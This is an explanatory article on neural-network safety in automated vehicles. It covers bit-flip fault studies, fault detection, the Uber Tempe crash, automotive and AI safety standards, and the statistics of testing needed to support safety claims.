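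These averages combine networks that differ widely. For images that the ImageNet networks had classified correctly, between 10% and 38% of the changes were critical, depending on the network. Some of this spread is probably due to chance. MobileNetV2, for example, changed its prediction in only 19 of the 3,000 runs on such images, so its percentage could easily be off by ten points.

*Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults* (Rahman, Laskar and Li, 2024), a longer version of the study, reports the same averages and tries two other ways of grouping the ImageNet classes. One merges all road vehicles, and the other uses finer groups and moves weapons into set A.

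| Grouping | Critical share of fault-free errors | Critical share of changes, images first classified correctly | Critical share of changes, images first misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6–8% | 10–37% | 14–37% |
| Vehicles merged | 5–7% | 5–40% | 13–37% |
| Finer groups | 8–10% | 21–40% | 21–43% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that a larger share of errors is critical when hardware faults cause them, however the classes are grouped. This is true on average, but when the vehicle classes were merged, the lowest critical share for faults among the networks was 5%, no higher than for fault-free errors.

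A safety engineer might also dispute the rule itself. In CIFAR-100, oaks and tulips are both in set B, so mistaking a roadside oak for a tulip counts as harmless. Braking for a person who isn't there also counts as harmless, although a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind.

### Why bit flips cause stranger mistakes

The networks store each number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and 23 for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

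Rahman and colleagues flipped bits in the layer outputs of four network designs, testing each of the 32 bit positions 1,000 times. Most critical errors came from the upper exponent bits. Ruospo and colleagues instead held bits of the weights at 0 or 1, and all their unsafe faults were also in the exponent.

A number that large can outweigh everything the network has computed from the image, so the output depends more on the fault than on the image. In examples listed by Laskar and colleagues, different flips made one CIFAR-100 network classify a tank, a bridge, a bus and a man as a clock or a keyboard. One ImageNet network repeatedly labelled images as "tench", a kind of fish, when they showed a police van, a limousine, a wolf and a street sign.

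A large margin offers little protection against such a disturbance. Averaged over the 12 ImageNet networks, the flips changed 1.9% of the correct predictions and 1.8% of the wrong ones, even though networks tend to have smaller margins on images they get wrong.

The critical share of 26% is also close to what random labels would produce. About 30% of the sampled ImageNet images belong to set A, and only these can lead to a critical error. If every fault replaced the label with a random one, slightly under 30% of the changes would be critical. Intrinsic errors are much less random because they still depend on the image. A network that misclassifies a minivan usually outputs another vehicle, such as a cab or a pickup.

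Both shares therefore depend on what the images show. If the networks made errors equally often on both sets, the shares would be more than three times as high on a street where every object belonged to set A, at about 21% for intrinsic errors and 87% for faults. The ratio between them would stay the same, but the figure of "under 10%" would not apply.

### How often each kind of error occurs

The number of critical errors depends on how often each kind of error occurs as well as on the share that is critical, so a high critical share doesn't by itself make faults the greater danger. The next table uses the study's average accuracies and shares to estimate the errors per 1,000 images, under the extreme assumption that a bit flips during every run.

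| Per 1,000 images | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a fault | 251 | 240 |
| Of these, critical | 16 | 39 |
| Predictions changed by a bit flip in every run | 19 | 13 |
| Of these, critical | 5 | 5 |

Real bit flips are far rarer than this assumption implies, but even under it, critical intrinsic errors outnumber critical changes due to faults by about three to one on ImageNet and eight to one on CIFAR-100.

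Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm’s Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, estimated how rare they are for a commercial chip. The Ethos-U55 is a small processor for neural networks, used in devices such as security cameras. The researchers wanted its SDC rate per inference, which is the probability that a bit flip silently corrupts the output of one run. For image classifiers, they counted an output as corrupted if its top class differed from that of the fault-free run. The rate is approximately

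SDC rate ≈ P_1 × S_1 + P_2 × S_2 + … + P_N × S_N

Each of the N terms stands for one bit of storage in the circuit during one clock cycle. P is the probability that the bit flips in that cycle, which is about 10⁻¹⁸, and S is the probability that such a flip corrupts the output. The formula leaves out runs with two flips because they are so unlikely. The researchers estimated S by simulating over two million flips per network and took P from published fault rates, so the result is an estimate rather than a count of failures in the field.

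The article's introduction puts the rate below 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ per inference, but its results section puts it at or above that figure for every version of the chip. Only the second statement fits the article's conclusion that all versions miss the strictest automotive target. The scale on the graphs for the most vulnerable of the three networks ends at 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

If the probability that a fault corrupts an inference's output is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, a pessimistic value, then faults in a chip running one inference every 0.3 milliseconds continuously would corrupt one output in nearly 5,000 years. Across a million such chips, they would corrupt one about every two days. If 26% of the corruptions were critical, as on ImageNet, a network with only one critical intrinsic error per billion images would still make about two million times as many critical errors as the faults caused. This calculation combines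 two studies of different networks and faults, and Tyagi and colleagues assume that error-correcting codes protect the chip's memory. A larger or less protected chip would have a higher fault rate, but the rate would have to be about two million times higher for faults to cause as many critical errors as the network makes without them.

An intrinsic error can also last longer than one caused by a transient hardware fault. A transient bit flip in a layer's output spoils the result for one camera image and normally doesn't affect the next, whereas an intrinsic error can recur in image after image while the scene looks much the same.

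The bit-flip experiments don't cover permanent faults, such as a stuck bit in a weight, which affects every image until someone repairs or replaces the chip. According to Angione and colleagues, even factory tests that cover 99% of the possible faults leave about 10 million undetected in a device with a billion gates, although many of these may never affect a computation. A tiny average rate across a fleet doesn't make a car with a harmful defect any safer.

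Laskar and colleagues expect the gap between the two critical shares to widen as networks become more accurate and chips more prone to faults. Faults would cause a larger fraction of the remaining errors in more accurate networks, but it is less clear that chips will become more prone to faults. Tyagi and colleagues estimated that the parts of the Ethos-U55 would cause 3.3 times fewer corruptions on average in 7-nanometre technology than in the older 16-nanometre technology. They also note that faults in the logic between the storage bits matter more than they used to.

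The study supports protecting the chip even when the network is imperfect, because hardware faults cause a worse mix of errors. It doesn't show that faults cause more harm than intrinsic errors. Hardware protection also can't replace work on the network, since two fault-free copies of a circuit compute the same wrong label and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

### Two different references

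The two critical shares also use different references. Laskar and colleagues compared fault-free outputs with the truth, but faulty outputs with the golden prediction. The second comparison can give odd results when the golden prediction is wrong.

In one example, the intact network labelled a photograph of a scuba diver "snorkel". This is a critical intrinsic error because the network mistook a person for an object. Ten recorded bit flips changed this output, and all ten counted as harmless because "snorkel" is in set B and changes that start from set B are never critical. One flip restored the correct label, "scuba diver". Others produced labels such as "cradle", "broccoli" and "microwave", which still missed the person and were critical errors when compared with the correct label.

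In one study, an intact network labelled a man "chimpanzee", and five bit flips changed this to labels such as "mushroom" and "clock". The study counted all five as critical errors caused by a fault, although the network had failed to recognize the man before the fault.

Comparing the faulty output with the true label, and reporting separately how many critical errors the fault added and how many it removed, would avoid both problems. The effect on the 26% is hard to judge. When an image was originally classified correctly, the golden prediction matches the true label, and the critical shares for these images lie in much the same range as the others. The mismatch between golden prediction and true label is therefore probably not the main reason for the ratio of 4.1.

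### When does a changed output count as safe?

Ruospo and colleagues call a fault safe if the top class stays the same and its score changes by less than 5%, whether or not the class is important. This rule depends entirely on the golden output, so it can be misleading when that output is wrong or uncertain. The table gives invented examples for a picture of a pedestrian, with the 5% taken as a share of the golden score.

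| Golden output | Faulty output | Verdict | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Signpost", 0.98 | "Signpost", 0.97 | Safe | The network still misses the pedestrian |
| "Signpost", 0.98 | "Signpost", 0.80 | Unsafe | The wrong answer became less confident |
| "Signpost", 0.50 | "Pedestrian", 0.52 | Unsafe | The fault happened to correct the error |
| "Pedestrian", 0.51 | "Pedestrian", 0.49 | Safe | A car that brakes at scores above 0.50 no longer brakes |

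When two classes are nearly tied, a fault that disturbs the output slightly can swap them and be counted as unsafe. The same disturbance counts as safe when one class leads clearly. The measured share of unsafe faults therefore depends partly on how many near-ties the test images produce. A rounding difference could have caused the same swap without a fault.

Experiments by Ruospo and colleagues suggest that a single image can greatly affect how many faults are unsafe. Of the seven pictures for their object detector, the one with overlapping horses had the most unsafe faults in every layer. The increase was largest in the first layer, at about 10%. In one case the damaged network detected a single sheep instead of the horses. The researchers attribute the peak to the complexity of the scene. But they also count any change in the number of detected objects as unsafe, so a picture with many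 objects gives the detector more ways to fail.

Their results also differed between the two networks. In the digit-reading network, the share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, than in the fully connected layers near the output. In the object detector, only the first convolutional layer differed noticeably from the others. Ruospo and colleagues conclude that engineers have to analyse each network separately, and that even updating the weights could change the assessment.

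A team could make the 5% rule more informative by recording each test image's true label and golden margin. It could then report unsafe faults separately for images that the intact network classifies correctly with a comfortable margin. This needs no further fault injections, only the labels.

### Finding a fault in a network that makes mistakes anyway

Engineers know which runs of an experiment contain a hardware fault, but they have to find out whether a deployed system has one. A wrong answer is poor evidence of a fault because a fault-free network also gives wrong answers.

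Suppose a permanent fault raises a network's error rate from 4.0% to 4.9%. An inspector who relied on the error rate alone would need about 3,100 labelled images for an 80% chance of noticing the change, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparing outputs with stored golden predictions takes far fewer images and doesn't require labels. If the fault changes 12 outputs in 1,000, as in the invented counts for the first comparison of golden and faulty outputs, about 250 images give a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference.

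This works only if a fault-free chip reproduces the stored outputs exactly. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that changing only the batch altered some answers to programming problems. With such changes, an inspector would suspect almost every healthy server after a few dozen problems. Allowing small differences in the scores would reduce the false alarms, but it would also hide faults with small effects.

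Stored outputs also become invalid whenever the network gets new weights, and they cover only the stored inputs. Angione and colleagues note that some silent corruptions occur only with certain data, temperatures or voltages, so a chip can pass the test and fail later. For large clusters that train AI models, they suggest repeating randomly chosen training steps on other machines and comparing the results. This tests the chips on real work, but it needs extra machines and works only if fault-free machines produce matching results.

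A car's camera network has no golden (fault-free) prediction to compare with its output for the image it is processing. One earlier method reruns the network when its confidence is low. Angione and colleagues consider relying on confidence alone dangerous, since a network may give a wrong answer with high confidence. Low confidence may also come from a half-hidden pedestrian rather than a fault in the chip.

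They propose to monitor the numbers inside the network instead. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Before deployment, run the intact network on 10,000 test images and note the largest number in the first layer's output for each. The highest of these becomes the threshold. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, it was 9.03.
2. In use, compute the first layer for each new image and stop if its largest number exceeds the threshold.
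3. Repeat the computation. If the number is now normal, the fault was transient. If it is still too high, report a lasting fault.

The researchers tested the threshold on 38,500 runs of each of two networks, flipping a single bit in a simulated chip during the first layer. For ResNet-20, 2.5% of the runs ended with a different label. The threshold caught 96.3% of these and needlessly stopped 0.43% of the runs in which the flip had not changed the label. For MobileNetV2, it caught 98.3% of the runs with a changed label and needlessly stopped 0.23% of the others. The threshold added negligible computation, and stopping a corrupted run after the first layer saved about 99% of that run's computation. The test did not cover faults in later layers.

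This detector largely avoids confusing intrinsic errors with faults because it checks whether the numbers are normal and ignores the answer. ResNet-20 mislabels about 8.5% of its test images without a fault. The threshold is the maximum over all the test images, so none of the mislabeled images exceeds it, and the detector gives no warning of these errors.

The threshold check can still flag an unusual image as a fault. If new images resemble the 10,000 test images, about one in 10,000 will exceed the threshold on a fault-free chip. At 30 images per second, that is one false alarm every five or six minutes. Repeating the computation gives the same high number, so step 3 would report a permanent fault. Because real bit flips are so rare, almost all alarms would come from unusual images.

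A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, and Angione and colleagues found that raising it hardly changed the share of harmful faults detected, probably because bit flips in the exponent produce numbers far above the normal range. After an alarm, the system could also run a stored test image with a known golden output. If the outputs matched, an unusual camera image would be a more likely explanation than a broken chip, although a defect that appears only with certain data could still go undetected.

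## What do safety standards say about harm from a system that has no fault?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The automated driving system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

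### The changing classes in Tempe

The software assigned each detected object to a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the tracking history and started again. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

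| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
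| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the lanes the whole time, but each time the software changed her class, it dropped her earlier positions from the calculation. When a class lasted long enough to build up a history, the software combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted movement along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

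The lost seconds mattered because Uber had limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. Stopping from about 20 metres per second (45 mph) within those limits takes roughly 42 metres. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds, when the software first predicted a collision.

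The system then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had built in this delay to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. After that second, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The design didn't allow maximum braking just to make an impact less severe, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

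The NTSB named a human failure as the probable cause. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, but she was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They also listed contributing factors:

- Uber assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about the tendency to stop paying attention to an automated system.
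- The pedestrian, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee automated-vehicle testing sufficiently.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. The changing classifications were therefore one cause among several, and a working safeguard might have kept them from causing harm.

### What the hardware target covers

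Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with dangerous malfunctions. IEC 61508 is its general standard for electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both distinguish two causes of malfunction. Random hardware failures, such as a worn-out component or a bit flip, occur at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate their rate. Systematic faults, such as a programming mistake, cause the same failure whenever the same conditions return.

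The standards set numerical targets for random hardware failures. For systematic faults in software, they instead prescribe reviews, tests, documentation and other working methods, which become stricter as the risk increases. ISO 26262 grades the risk in four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D. The target at ASIL D, the strictest, is for random hardware failures to violate a given safety goal less than once in 100 million hours on average (10⁻⁸ per hour). A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, could still have three or four such violations a year.

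This target does not cover errors that a neural network makes on working hardware. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists 10⁻⁸ as the "Probability of Failure per Hour" for ASIL D without mentioning this exclusion. If the target did apply to such errors, a network processing 30 camera images per second, or 108,000 an hour, could make only about one dangerous error in ten trillion images.

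The vocabulary of functional safety can nevertheless describe a network's errors. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the network's error as

G = sum of O(x) over all inputs x for which N(x) ≠ f(x)

Here N(x) is the network's output, f(x) the correct answer, and O(x) the probability that input x occurs in use. If a network misreads only two kinds of scene, which make up 0.03% and 0.01% of its inputs in use, then G is 0.0004. Bensalem and colleagues point out that G is equivalent to a measure in IEC 61508, the probability that a system fails on a random demand. But G counts every wrong output, including errors that could never hurt anyone.

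A neural network fits poorly into the category of systematic faults. Engineers can design conventional software to a specification and argue that it may be free of faults, an idea called "possible perfection". A network has no complete specification, and its failures are too easy to find for anyone to claim it is perfect. A safety argument therefore has to deal with errors that remain after careful development, even though the functional safety standards give no acceptable rate for them.

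### Known and unknown hazards

The Tempe car followed its design, but the design was inadequate for the street. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards as "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Under the standard, their cause is a functional insufficiency, which can be an incomplete specification or a performance limit. The Tempe system had both, since its designers had not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk and its classifier kept switching between classes.

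ISO 21448 divides all the scenarios a vehicle might meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to shrink the two hazardous areas. They analyse the scenarios in area 2 and change the design, or restrict where the vehicle may drive, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for scenarios in area 3 through road tests, simulation and analysis, but these cannot prove that area 3 is empty. A hazardous scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when someone discovers it, and to area 1 when a change makes it harmless.

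After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed, and to let the system brake up to its limit when a collision was unavoidable. In the terms of ISO 21448, these changes were meant to move a known hazard from area 2 towards area 1. The hazard was probably at least partly known before the crash, since the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations.

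A manufacturer using ISO 21448 has to define an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable, and validation targets for showing that the vehicle meets it. The criterion might be that the system causes no more injuries per kilometre than careful human drivers do. ISO 21448 leaves the values to the manufacturer, who must justify them.

### From an argument to 95% of frames

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, applies these ideas to AI. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is less formal than a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in the safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that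 uses AI to improve its performance.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general limit on a network's errors. ISO instead asks each project to make its own assurance argument. ISO explains in the introduction that the uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, to write detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk. Separate clauses cover quantitative targets, qualitative arguments and safety requirements for managing uncertainty.

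A published example shows how a number can enter such an argument. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a network that detects stop signs. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, belongs to the British committee that follows the ISO committee's work. His derivation has four steps:

1. A safety analysis of the vehicle determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles.
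2. The expected number of signs on that distance turns this limit into an acceptable probability of missing any single sign.
3. The camera's frame rate and the decision software determine in how many frames the network must detect a sign before the car responds.
4. The car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away the sign may be when the network detects it.

The network must therefore detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. Another requirement limits the error in a sign's position to 1.2 metres. Hawkins assumes that engineers deal with random hardware failures elsewhere, so the 95% requirement applies to a network running without a hardware fault. He doesn't give the figures behind the first three steps, so a reader can't check how the 95% follows from them.

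Whether 95% is enough also depends on how the misses are distributed. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, during which a camera taking 30 frames per second records about 173 frames. If the network misses 5% of them at random, it still detects the sign in about 164 frames. But intrinsic errors often recur from one frame to the next. Suppose 20 signs are each in view for equally long, and the network detects 19 of them in every frame but never detects the last one. It still meets the 95% requirement over all the frames. The assurance argument would have to exclude this case with a limit on misses for each sign or with evidence about how the misses are distributed.

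False detections are even harder to specify. Hawkins requires that, where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". An engineer could read this as a limit of 1% on frames with a false sign, or as a ban on false signs with a confidence score above 0.99. On the first reading, a network processing 30 frames per second could report a false sign every 3.3 seconds on average, and the decision software would have to filter these out. On the second, the network could report any number of false signs with a score of 0.98.

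The specification is already due for replacement. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned an earlier plan for a two-part PAS. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will contain definitions and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements. Later parts may add requirements for particular methods, including machine learning. Registration is an early stage, so manufacturers still have to work with the 2024 edition. ISO has also been preparing a separate technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, since June 2026.

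### Guidance for other machines

Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives general guidance. It is a technical report and sets no binding requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is adequate for Class III. A large pedestrian-detection network would be hard to place in Class I because it has no complete specification.

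Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover the properties, risk factors, methods and architectures of AI in safety functions, for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples. Its committee draft was open for comments until 11 April 2026.

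UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, whose third edition appeared in 2023. It requires a safety case and lists the subjects the case must cover, including machine learning, but it doesn't set a pass mark for safety. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to test whether the claims in the safety case remain true in use. If the safety case for the campus delivery robot claims that its network detects people at five metres, the operator could count late detections. Too many would mean the claim is no longer supported and the safety case needs revision.

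The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks more directly for a number. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, it asks applicants for quantified "generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. These bounds are hard to supply for large networks because theoretical limits are often far too loose to be useful. Applicants must also decide whether the residual risk calls for an extra layer of protection. EASA's first proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, builds on this work.

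### The accuracy duty in the EU AI Act

The standards above are largely voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding. Its Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the measures used for it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup systems.

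The Act requires providers to publish an accuracy figure but sets no minimum. A declared accuracy of 92% could be appropriate for one use and unacceptable for another. The Act also requires systems to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but this doesn't clearly require the same input to always produce the same output.

European standards are supposed to make these duties more precise, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. Ranjbar and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the tests and benchmarks for this purpose were still in development. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Duties for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in road traffic control, now start on 2 December 2027 instead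 of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in products subject to certain EU safety laws, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval laws. But the European Commission has to take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI under those laws.

### Who should choose the number?

Of these documents, only the functional safety standards set a failure rate in advance, and their figures are for hardware. The others let the manufacturer or the approving authority decide how many intrinsic errors are acceptable.

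One technical reason for this is that the same error can be dangerous in one part of a system and harmless in another. Ranjbar and colleagues describe a vehicle that controls itself using estimates from several networks. They write each estimate as the true state plus an error, which they assume stays within a known range. They then calculate every state the vehicle could reach with errors in that range. The design is safe if these states include no forbidden ones, such as positions off the track.

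They tested this approach in a simulator for small racing cars. Larger, more accurate networks for the car's sideways position and the track's width kept the car closer to its intended path, even when all the networks together used less computing power than those in a poorly distributed design. A single error limit for every network would have been too strict for some or too lenient for others. However, the method depends on the assumed range of errors. An engineer may be able to limit a position error to 20 centimetres, but there is no such limit for the error of missing a pedestrian.

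Bensalem and colleagues criticise the standards for offering only high-level principles and leaving the concrete methods to interpretation. They want statistical guarantees for the network that engineers can extend to the whole system. They acknowledge that performance requirements are easier to write for some tasks than for others. For object detection, the requirement can be a maximum error rate, but for a network that learns steering from rewards, engineers must translate the safety requirement into those rewards. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to a pedestrian detector than to AI in general.

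If manufacturers choose the number themselves, they also have an interest in choosing one they can meet. In Tempe, Uber largely assessed its own risks, and the NTSB found that federal guidance provided no means of evaluating an automated driving system. An outside reviewer could challenge a weak target if the manufacturer had to disclose it and explain how it was derived. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce, but of little use if nobody could show that a network met it. Showing this for rare failures takes a very large amount of testing.

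## How much fault-free testing does a safety claim need?

A manufacturer that sets its own limit on dangerous errors must show that its vehicle stays within that limit. The most direct evidence is a count of failures over a long run on working hardware. If the limit is strict, the count will probably be zero, and a short formula gives the highest failure rate consistent with that result.

### What a test without failures proves

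Suppose that trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure. A trial can be an image, an hour or a mile. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, 3,000 trials all succeed only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 trials can therefore rule out any p above 0.001 with 95% confidence.

For other values of n, the highest p that the result allows satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

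p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. The same reasoning gave the bounds in an uncertainty wrapper. At a 99% confidence level, the 3 becomes 4.6. The 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n if the test includes one failure and 6.3/n if it includes two.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this length would end without a failure at most 5% of the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is very different from a 95% probability that the system meets the bound. Calculating that probability requires a belief about the system from before the test.

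### Thousands of years and billions of miles

To show that dangerous intrinsic errors occur no more often than 10⁻⁸ per hour, the limit ISO 26262 sets for random hardware failures, a manufacturer would need to test for 300 million hours (3/10⁻⁸) without seeing one. This would take about 34,000 years on a single machine running day and night, or 3.4 years on 10,000 machines.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation for road deaths, using human drivers in the United States as their benchmark. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to support each of three claims with 95% confidence.

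| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one (no failures in the test) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row follows from the zero-failure formula. The second is much larger because it requires counting deaths, and the relative error of a count of x is about 1.96/√x. An error of 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The mileage in the third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

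Even 275 million miles of testing is likely to be enough only if the car is much safer than the claim requires. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of finishing with none. That chance rises to 22% for a car twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe.

### The older argument from aviation

Engineers faced this problem long before neural networks drove cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of the kind used for aircraft, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated that observing one failure would take over a million years with one test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

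They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from its trend as programmers find and repair bugs. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the aircraft requirement allows a probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet this limit, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

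Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. If a system gets one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A flight control computer can't benefit because it gets at least ten inputs per second. A neural network that processes a car's camera images gets about as many. A data centre can process stored images faster than a car records them, but someone still has to determine the right answer for each.

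Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief with new evidence. For an observer who starts with no useful belief, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 1% chance of surviving another 100,000. To claim after a 1,000-hour test that the median time to the next failure is a million hours, an observer must have believed before the test that it was nearly that long. Littlewood and Strigini add that this prior belief needs a scientific basis.

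Other writers have cited the article as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set one. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at the strictest safety level, while another acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

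### From wrong frames to accidents

Network tests usually measure errors per image, but vehicle safety targets limit failures per hour. At ten frames per second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour. A network that gets 1% of them wrong makes 360 errors an hour.

Many of these 360 errors would not cause an accident. Some are harmless, such as mistaking a bus for a lorry. A car also has a tracker, a program that follows objects from frame to frame. If the network misses a cyclist in one frame but detects her in the frames before and after, the tracker can fill the gap.

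How much the tracker helps depends on how the errors are spread over time. Suppose a pedestrian is always in view, the network misses the pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the tracker loses a pedestrian only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing five given frames is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. With 36,000 possible starting frames an hour, the tracker would lose a pedestrian about once in 32 years of continuous driving. If the network instead misses certain pedestrians for two seconds each, the 360 misses an hour come in runs of 20, and the tracker loses 18 pedestrians an hour at the same 1% error rate.

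Real errors are likely to come in runs, because successive frames look so alike. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) model decisions as independent but acknowledge that this is at best an approximation, because successive decisions may depend on one another.

Test evidence is also weaker when errors tend to come in runs. If a network makes no mistakes on 30,000 independent frames, its error rate is at most 0.01% at a 95% confidence level. But the frames might show only 300 pedestrians, each for 100 frames. If the network gets each pedestrian either right in every frame or wrong in every frame, the test contains only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1%.

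The records must also distinguish kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if all four were missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that even a cautious analysis of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

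Identifying the wrong decisions is also difficult. When the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so the answer depends on their simulation.

### The operational profile

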